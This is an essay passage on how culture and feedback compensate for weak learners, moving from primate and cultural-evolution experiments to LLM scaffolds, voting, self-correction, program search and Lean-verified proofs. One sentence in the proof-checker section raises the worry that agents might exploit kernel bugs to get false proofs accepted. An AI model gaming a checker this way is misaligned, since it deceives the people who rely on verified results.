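A much larger comparison, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), suggests that the gap between humans and other apes starts with social skills. It tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with human carers. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. On these the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68%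 right, and the orangutans 59%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at using the stick. The other six tasks concerned other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration. On these the children got about 74% right and both kinds of ape between 33% and 36%.

Herrmann and colleagues infer that small children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than being better than chimpanzees at thinking in general, and that they later use these skills to acquire language, mathematics and other abilities. If so, Chollet is right that culture supplies most of an adult's abilities, but Yudkowsky is also right that only a certain kind of brain can acquire them. The sanctuary chimpanzees were around people every day and learned very little from them.

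The tie on the physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. The tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons performed about as well as apes on the same tasks, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for birds. On the social tasks, the experimenter was always human, which may have favoured the children.

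### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that a culture can know much more than any of its members. One of his examples is manioc, a root that can release cyanide unless cooks prepare it in several laborious steps. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* recounts how people have handed these steps down for generations without understanding what each one does. A cook who skipped a step that seemed pointless might slowly poison the family. Henrich calls a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain". New techniques often come from accidents, small changes and combinations of old ideas, so a large, well-connected population should find more techniques and lose fewer.

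Experiments give this some support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a 2024 review, finds that cumulative improvement is more likely in larger groups and in groups whose members are only partly connected. In a 2015 experiment by Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, participants built virtual totem poles with tools they first had to make using other tools. Boyd says in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that people who could learn from others outperformed people working alone by a wider margin as the task got harder.

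But groups can waste much of their members' ability. MIRI's reply to Chollet cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. The match shows that one strong player can beat many weaker ones who have access to much the same books. Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so the match does not show that he could have won without a culture.

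*Limits to Learning* takes Henrich's view further than the evidence allows. It observes that Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years and that a better system had to come from outside. It concludes that the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees is "small to none", because people copied nearly everything clever they do. But the essay also holds that evolution has programmed people, unlike chimpanzees, to imitate constantly. A brain that can absorb a number system from a few lessons differs greatly from one that can't, and most people would call that a difference in intelligence. It would also count as one under Chollet's later definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills.

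### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019, Derex and colleagues tested whether people need to understand a tool to improve it. They built a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track and had four spokes, each with a movable weight. Each weight had 12 possible positions, so the wheel had 20,736 possible settings. Students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and each one after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. On their last attempt, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154.

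After their attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last averaged 4.5, so their understanding had not improved even though the wheels had. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, which made no clear difference to the speeds. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the centre and which way the wheel is unbalanced, but the theories were usually wrong or covered only one of these factors. Students who inherited a correct theory of one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other.

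A team in Lyon doubted the test of understanding. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by one of its members, explains that every question offered "no difference" as an answer, which was never correct. Students who assumed that the three answers were equally common would get about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon team repeated the experiment with longer tests that left out this answer and found that understanding rose as the wheels got faster. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, then ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The written theories, which they scored from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but higher scores on the ten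 pairs were not. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing finished ones.

These replications show that understanding can grow along with performance, but not that performance depends on it. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested for this dependence in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. Some of their 900 participants adjusted the weights on a digital wheel. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that followed the same physics. A third group moved sliders whose payoffs had been shuffled at random, so participants could not use any theory to predict a good setting. Even in this group, average payoffs rose by 1.3 pence per generation in one experiment and 1.0 in another. Participants could still see which inherited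 setting had paid well and keep it.

People whose sliders followed the underlying physics earned about 11 pence more per attempt in the first experiment, but part of that was luck, because beginners tend to choose symmetrical settings and those happened to pay. In a second experiment that removed this advantage, they earned about 4 pence more, mainly because they improved faster over the first three generations. Seeing the wheel itself made no measurable difference.

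The shuffled-slider experiment is the closest human parallel to a fixed-weight model in a scaffold. Each participant starts with no knowledge of the task, reads a short record of earlier attempts, makes a few more and passes the record on. The results improve even though no participant's understanding does. This supports the modest claim about single tasks, but it leaves open whether such a chain could keep improving on new kinds of problem, because the task never changed and every attempt received an exact score.

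Critics of Henrich make a similar point about real technology. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* grants that blind copying works while conditions stay the same, but says people will often need to know why a technique worked if the usual material runs out or the tool has to do a new job. Osiurak and Reynaud, in *The elephant in the room*, complain that most theories of cumulative technology focus on teaching and imitation and neglect the ability to reason about physical objects. On the other side, Saral and colleagues cite interviews with bow-makers among the Hadza, a people in Tanzania who hunt for food. The interviews suggest that skilled makers have only a limited grasp of how a bow's design affects its performance. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* suggests why this need not matter much in daily life. Once a culture has refined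 its tools for long enough, an individual's own ideas will rarely beat them, so copying without question can be the better policy.

Copying without understanding also preserves mistakes. An experiment by Saral, Singh and colleagues found that chains of participants can develop and keep costly practices that do nothing, because people find them appealing. The researchers compare these practices to bloodletting and divination. The effect of bloodletting was harder to judge than the speed of a wheel, which is easy to time with a clock, because a doctor could not see what would have happened to the patient otherwise.

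### Evolution as a very simple learner

Evolution is the extreme case of feedback working without understanding, and it produced every brain on Earth. Organisms vary, some leave more descendants than others, and their offspring inherit whatever made the difference.

It is extremely slow. Take the simplest case, in which each offspring has one parent and carriers of a variant leave $1+s$ descendants for every one that others leave. If $p_0$ is the variant's share of the population at the start and $p_t$ its share after $t$ generations, then

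$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = (1+s)^t\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A genetic variant with a 1% reproductive advantage needs about 930 generations to spread from one individual in 10,000 to half the population, or about 23,000 years at 25 years per generation. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a single new copy of such a variant has only about a 2% chance of escaping loss by accident, so on average it has to arise about fifty times before it spreads.

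Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor some 6 million years ago, or about 240,000 human generations, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Even with only 10,000 breeding adults per generation, that is 2.4 billion lives, and the ancestor already had a good brain. Each life gave very little information, since one cannot tell from a count of surviving offspring which of thousands of genes helped.

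Some designs stay out of reach no matter how many trials are run. Yudkowsky notes that no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them, while engineers can plan ahead and so build with steel and wheels.

Evolution shows that a great deal of feedback can compensate for a very crude learning algorithm, but not that feedback can work without one. Every gain lasted because it changed the genes, and without inheritance, billions of lives would have produced no lasting improvement. The closest parallel in AI is training, in which feedback changes the weights. Evolution also produced brains, which learn much faster than evolution does because they improve within one lifetime. It then produced culture, which preserves those improvements after the individual dies.

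Culture in turn changed what evolution favoured. *Limits to Learning* gives the example of cooking, which allowed smaller teeth and a shorter gut, and argues that the growing stock of knowledge favoured larger brains and longer childhoods. If that is right, the rows and columns of the earlier table are not fully independent, since human brains are good at using culture partly because they evolved with it.

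### Does scaffolding help people?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, asked in 2024 how much scaffolding helps people to reason. Developers were then wrapping models in elaborate loops of perceiving, thinking and acting, but the agents remained unreliable, which he attributed to the models themselves. He saw a parallel in people. School teaches them facts but rarely changes how they approach a problem, and he thought lessons in critical thinking, self-help books and training in rationality had achieved little. Experts choose from many well-practised tricks to suit the situation instead of following a fixed procedure. Millidge therefore expected more from models that learn directly from their environment than from a better loop, although he recognised that fast and reliable feedback is often hard to get.

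These are informal observations, and they concern only part of what a scaffold does. Advice on how to think may do little for people, but pencil and paper let them multiply numbers they can't multiply in their heads. A programmer who can run the tests will fix bugs they would miss by reading the code. Most of the scaffold in the login repair was practical help like this. Millidge makes an exception for long-term memory and planning, which human brains have built in and language models lacked. A scaffold that supplies them to a model has no close equivalent among the methods people learn at school.

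People have also had thousands of years to fit their tools and institutions to human brains, while developers have had only a few years to fit scaffolds to language models. So the disappointing loops of 2024 may have been poor examples of what a scaffold can do.

Another difference between people and models favours Millidge's conclusion. A learner driver recites the steps for changing lanes at first but no longer needs to after a few months, whereas a model with fixed weights still needs its instructions.

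## How can feedback make up for a weak model, and when does it fail?

The people with the shuffled sliders could not tell why some settings paid better than others, but they earned more by trying settings and keeping the good ones. A scaffold can use a language model similarly, by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping an answer that a checker accepts. Simple arithmetic shows how much this can help a weak model.

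### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, that the attempts are independent, and that a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model is right 2% of the time, 100 attempts give it an 87% chance of producing at least one correct answer for a checker to accept. If it is right one time in a million, 100 attempts give it a 0.01% chance, and it would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance. The checker is equally good in both cases, but if it only accepts or rejects answers, it can help only with problems the model is able to solve in the attempts it gets.

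The formula overestimates how many problems repeated attempts will solve when the problems differ in difficulty and the calculation uses their average success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses answers to 128 maths problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. On average, the model is right 27% of the time. If it had that chance on every problem, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

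With thousands of attempts per problem, the model produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems. But taking its most common answer to each problem gets only about 43% right, so the difficulty is in picking out the correct answers.

### A checker that makes mistakes

Suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones, and that the model is right 2% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the model gives 20 right answers, and the checker accepts them all. It also accepts 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers are right, or 29%. More attempts produce more of both kinds in the same proportion, so they can't raise this figure. In general, if the checker accepts a share $f$ of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

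$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

Iyengar shows that if a system submits one accepted answer at random, its chance of success is the chance that an accepted answer is correct multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. In the example, the system succeeds 2% of the time with one attempt, 15% with ten and 29% with a hundred, which is its limit. A model that was right 20% of the time would reach 83% with the same checker.

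Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in practice. They used two sets of short programming tasks. Each task came with a few tests, and other researchers had later written much more thorough ones. The original tests served as the checker, and the thorough tests showed whether the accepted programs really worked. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the thorough tests more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, which limits how far developers can replace a larger model with many tries by a smaller one. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would shrink it.

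Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of accepting a program with a hidden bug against the benefit of accepting a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts cost nothing. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard tasks, where a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong.

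One of Iyengar's results seems to point the other way. On one of the same task sets, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, but stronger models make fewer of them. If the strong model were right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's.

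Checkers also reject good answers, which matters most when there are few attempts. Iyengar reports that an agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software bugs on its first attempt. When another model could reject its fixes, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after a rejection. With four or more attempts, strict screening was worthwhile.

Adding more checks helps only if they fail on different answers. Iyengar found that a third of wrong maths answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models judging them. Taking nine verdicts instead of one made almost no difference on the maths answers, though it added as much as 4.8 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem with tests that a model writes for itself. When the code and the tests shared a false premise, going from 5 tests to 30 barely reduced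 how often the system chose a wrong program when a right one was available. In the login repair, a model could write both the code and a test on the false assumption that the project measured times in milliseconds, and the code would pass.

### Errors over a long task

Small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time and every step has to be right, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) finds that an accumulation of small random errors fits models' falling accuracy on several long tasks better than a breakdown in reasoning does.

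One remedy is a better model, because cutting the error rate to a tenth allows runs about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could execute in one response. GPT-5 executed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

The other remedy is to have the model do each step several times and take a vote. With three independent votes, the majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which happens with probability

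$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.0003$$

The same calculation for more votes gives the following results.

| Votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 71% |
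| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Every two extra votes cut the error rate about thirtyfold, so the cost grows much more slowly than the length of task the system can handle.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting in a system called MAKER to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require at least 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution had failed beyond five or six disks.

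MAKER made separate calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The scaffold kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If there are only two candidate answers and the model gives the right one with probability $p$, a rule that requires a lead of $k$ votes picks the right one with probability

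$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give 99.9%. MAKER finished it without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues present this approach as an alternative to relying on ever better models.

The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers put the strategy in the prompt and defined the steps in advance, so the model never had to work out what to do. They acknowledge that this tests execution rather than insight, and that nobody knows how many important problems break down into such small steps. The model also had to be right more than half the time on every step, and its errors had to be nearly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps failed repeatedly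 more often than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted reduced these repeated errors.

MAKER also lost no information between steps, because it passed on the exact position of every disk. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that over a million steps, the chance of losing something at each handover must be about one in a million or less, however good the voting is. A half-finished software project can rarely be described as briefly and completely as the positions of the disks.

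### When the votes share a mistake

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line. With 11 pieces in each block, it takes 143 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini rarely got beyond this size when it handled each move in a separate call, even with voting. It made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the model gives the right move 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing it to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further. GPT-5.2 had the same problem on larger versions of the puzzle, mostly on different moves.

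They addressed this by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and by combining predictions that started from different positions. With these changes, o4-mini reached 13 pieces, or 195 moves, without outside help. The scaffold had caused part of the difficulty by dividing the task so finely that the model could not detect when a move led to trouble.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much shared mistakes weaken a vote. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, uses it to convert $N$ votes into an equivalent number of independent ones,

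$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. Telling each voter to use a different strategy did not solve the problem.

Taking a majority vote across different models may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Choosing the right model for each question would have produced a nearly perfect score, but the votes alone were not enough to identify that model.

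### Does feedback have to come from outside?

MAKER relied on voting and had no external feedback about whether its moves were right. Voting can make a model reliable at things it usually gets right, but it can't correct a mistake the model usually makes. An alternative is to have the model review its own answer.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that models of the time did worse after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school maths problems, but only 89.0% after reviewing its answers twice. When the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising correct answers, its score rose to 97.5%. The models could not reliably tell which of their answers were right, so they changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The answer key supplied the missing information, but anyone who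 had the key would not need the model to solve the problems.

Huang and colleagues also had three copies of a model debate maths problems. The debate used nine responses per problem and got 83.0% right, whereas a simple vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds that debate's most consistent effect on a group of models was to make them agree more strongly on errors.

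Newer models are better at reviewing their own work. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on several kinds of task and found that having the models review their answers helped on average on every kind. The gains were largest on a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false to make a long formula true. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on it rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check, since the model only has to go through the formula with its proposed values. On a set of expert-level questions, the same model's score rose only from 11.0% to 13.5%. Reviewing changed at most 2.1% of all answers to the logic puzzle from right to wrong, but up to 13% on some other tasks.

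Feedback doesn't always have to come from outside, because a model can catch its own mistake if checking an answer is easier than finding it. But Stav and colleagues did not test whether using the same amount of computation for fresh attempts would have helped as much, and debate failed that comparison in 2023.

Models still have trouble finding their own errors when checking is hard. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could fix a mistake once told where it was, but could not reliably find it themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that models did worse at correcting mistakes when given their own guesses about where the mistakes were. With these hints, the share of errors GPT-3.5 corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5%. The strongest of the three models in that comparison corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, perhaps because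 it was right 94% of the time and only its hard errors were left.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much outside information helps models improve flawed answers. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with or without a user's comment, then repeated the test with flawed answers from real conversations. The table gives the share of problems each model fixed.

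| | Planted errors, no comment | Planted errors, with comment | Real conversations, no comment | Real conversations, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model | 86% | 96% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, the smaller model | 43% | 78% | 26% | 53% |

The comments helped the smaller model more, but it still did worse with them than the larger model did without them. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because the scoring model's judgments of the repairs in those conversations agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

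A model acting as a judge often missed the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the larger model had fixed a planted error only because of the comment. A stronger model preferred the corrected version to the uncorrected one just 55% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was also worse at judging errors it could not fix by itself, which makes a model a poor substitute for outside feedback on those errors.

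Models can also fail to use good feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models repeatedly revised their answers using comments from another model that had the correct answers. Their accuracy levelled off below what such good comments should have made possible. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the models failed to act on the comments, not because the comments were flawed. A weak model may therefore need feedback more than a strong one does but be less able to use it.

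### What makes feedback useful

Feedback does the most for a weak model when it is accurate, informative, fast and cheap to repeat.

The weaker the model, the more accurate the checker has to be. Suppose 90% of accepted answers have to be right. If the model is right half the time, the checker can accept at most one in nine of the wrong answers. If the model is right 2% of the time, the checker can accept only about one in 440 of them. If the model is right one time in a million, the limit is about one in 9 million. Proof checkers in mathematics can meet such a standard, but ordinary software tests generally can't. Liu and colleagues also conclude that external feedback is only as useful as it is accurate and relevant.

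Informative feedback can raise the chance of success from one attempt to the next, whereas the formula for $k$ attempts assumes that this chance stays the same. A four-digit combination lock that only opens or stays shut can take 10,000 attempts. If it also showed which digits were correct, ten would always be enough, since one could try 0000, 1111 and so on and note which digits matched. An error message that identifies the faulty line helps a programmer in the same way. Feedback can sometimes help a model succeed even when its chance on the first attempt is tiny, provided that the model can understand the feedback and act on it.

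Fast feedback matters most for this kind of step-by-step improvement. A scaffold can run a hundred independent attempts at once, but attempts that build on earlier results have to run one after another. A hundred such rounds take less than two hours if each needs a one-minute test, but more than eight years if each needs a month-long experiment.

Failed attempts can do harm, which limits how freely an agent can try again. It can repeatedly break a copy of a program without consequences, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Feedback from people is also expensive. Liu and colleagues note that it often requires experts to keep watching and correcting the agent. Systems that search for new algorithms with automatic scoring usually meet all four conditions. An agent that advises a company on strategy may meet none, since the results can take years and the company can't tell how another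 strategy would have done.

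## What happens when a checker can score every attempt?

Feedback is most likely to make up for a weak learning algorithm in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often score every attempt. Since 2023, researchers have built loops that make thousands or millions of scored attempts at a single problem. In 2026, teams of AI agents working with proof checkers produced some of the longest proofs in mathematics.

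### Searching for programs

Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. One of the problems is to find the largest cap set, a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496.

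Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had the model write a short function that gives each point a priority. An ordinary program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one to a set unless it would complete a line. The function's score was the size of the finished set. The scaffold discarded functions that crashed or took too long and stored the others with their scores. It then showed the model two of the better ones and asked for an improved version. A run took around a million attempts, and the model's weights stayed fixed. The search found a cap set of 512 points.

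AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, does the same with whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a population of programs, each a possible solution. The model changes some of the better programs, a checker scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

The user normally supplies the checker, a description of the problem and a simple starting program. Preparing these can be hard work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, because many details of what they wanted became clear only once the search was running.

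### How much comes from the loop and how much from the model?

The AlphaEvolve paper tests the system's parts by removing them one at a time (ablation) on two problems: finding faster ways to multiply matrices, and fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. One version always gave the model the same starting program, so later attempts could not build on earlier ones. Another left the background information out of the prompt, and another used only a small model. All of them did worse than the full system. The loop therefore helped by more than giving the model many chances, but it did not make up for a smaller model within the attempts allowed.

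The value of each part depends on the others, so these results can't be used to assign each part a percentage of the credit. For example, according to DeepMind, FunSearch needed millions of attempts and didn't benefit from a larger model, while AlphaEvolve needed only thousands and did benefit from a stronger one. A larger model likely didn't help FunSearch because the task was to write only 10 to 20 lines of code, which left little room for improvement.

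*CodeEvolve* (2025) ran different models in an open-source loop similar to AlphaEvolve. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, the loop slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results for packing 26 or 32 circles into a square. It did worse at packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, with a side length of 4.028 to AlphaEvolve's 3.930. With Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 models, the same loop got 3.938, closing about nine-tenths of the gap.

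The design of the loop also affected how many attempts were needed and how good the final result was. With 26 circles, a naive version needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. With 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve.

Outside knowledge also helps, because a checker can only score the ideas the model proposes. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added a step that searches for relevant research before the model proposes a change. On a task of predicting the properties of molecules, the starting program scored 0.791. The loop raised this to 0.797 without the research step and 0.815 with it. Without research, no later generation improved on the best program from the first.

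### Changing the weights during the search

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja et al., 2026) compares this kind of search with one that also trains the model. Its system, TTT-Discover, works on one problem at a time. A run has 50 rounds of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in total. After each round, the system scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make the better ones more likely. A run costs about $500 with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

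Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score, which is the wrong aim when a single excellent solution is enough. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the score of an attempt, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attempts from a given starting program, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best scores count. Suppose one strategy always scores 1, while another scores 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The safe strategy has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. But with $\beta=5$, the formula gives it 5 and the risky strategy 12.7, so training favours the strategy that occasionally does very well.

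TTT-Discover also reuses earlier programs as starting points. It gives priority to those that have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

The table compares it with two methods that keep the weights fixed. One makes 25,600 separate attempts and keeps the best, and the other is OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three used the same model and the same number of attempts.

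| Problem | Better score | Best human | Separate attempts | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Removing noise from data on blood cells | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
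| Fast code for an H100 chip, in microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | Not reported | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, in millions of points | Higher | 847.7 | 772.4 | Not reported | 848.4 |

TTT-Discover did best on every row, but not on everything Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried. A later version of AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610 on the second inequality, and on another programming task TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry. The comparison with OpenEvolve is also somewhat unfair, because OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model ran out of space before finishing many of its responses.

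On Erdős's problem, a different model beat AlphaEvolve using only separate attempts, with no evolutionary loop. AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924 using an evolutionary loop around Google's older Gemini 2.0 models.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the search for fast H100 code with parts of the system removed, to separate the effects of reuse and training. These are the best running times, in microseconds.

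| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training for the best score | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reusing programs cut the time by more than half without any change to the weights, a larger gain than training produced, but the code was still slower than the best human entry's time of 1,371. Ordinary training added almost nothing, while training for the best score took the system past the human result. Updating the weights was enough only with a learning algorithm that suited the problem and good earlier programs to work from.

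This is the most direct evidence so far that a better learning algorithm can improve a scaffold that already has plentiful, accurate feedback. It comes from one run of each version on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve the reduced versions. The runs had equal numbers of attempts, but training took extra computation.

Outsiders have confirmed some of the results. The organisers of the chip-programming competition reviewed the winning code and found its strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. ThetaEvolve, a separate system that also trains during the search, improved AlphaEvolve's bound on the first inequality from 1.50317 to 1.50314 with a much smaller model, although it started from AlphaEvolve's solution. But the comparison between fixed and changing weights comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own runs.

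TTT-Discover also provides only part of what people want from a better learner, because it trains the model to solve one problem without requiring the new weights to help with any other. Its success depends on what the score measures. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the noise-removal program, warned that a better score on such a benchmark may not lead to new biological insights.

### A checker for proofs

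TTT-Discover needs scores that can improve gradually, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof. The large proofs of 2026 used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in full logical detail. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step. Mathematicians call rewriting a proof in this form "formalisation", and have built a shared library of formalised results called Mathlib.

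A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people using AI found a burst of bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some worried that agents would exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent do so without being told to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building checkers that are proved correct.

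Even a perfect kernel can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file. People still have to check that it is the statement they meant.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to formalise it, which people expected to take years. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a formalisation in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

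Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, built with collaborators. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the statements and their dependencies, so agents can see what still needs a proof and work on different parts at once. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, so agents can find and reuse earlier results.

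This is strong evidence that a scaffold can determine whether a long project succeeds. Lean was available in the failed attempts too, so accurate feedback on each proof had not been enough to keep the agents organised. But this was not a controlled experiment, and about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine code, came from the failed attempts. The result also doesn't show how a weaker model would have done on the same platform. The model used was an internal research version roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and it produced about six billion tokens.

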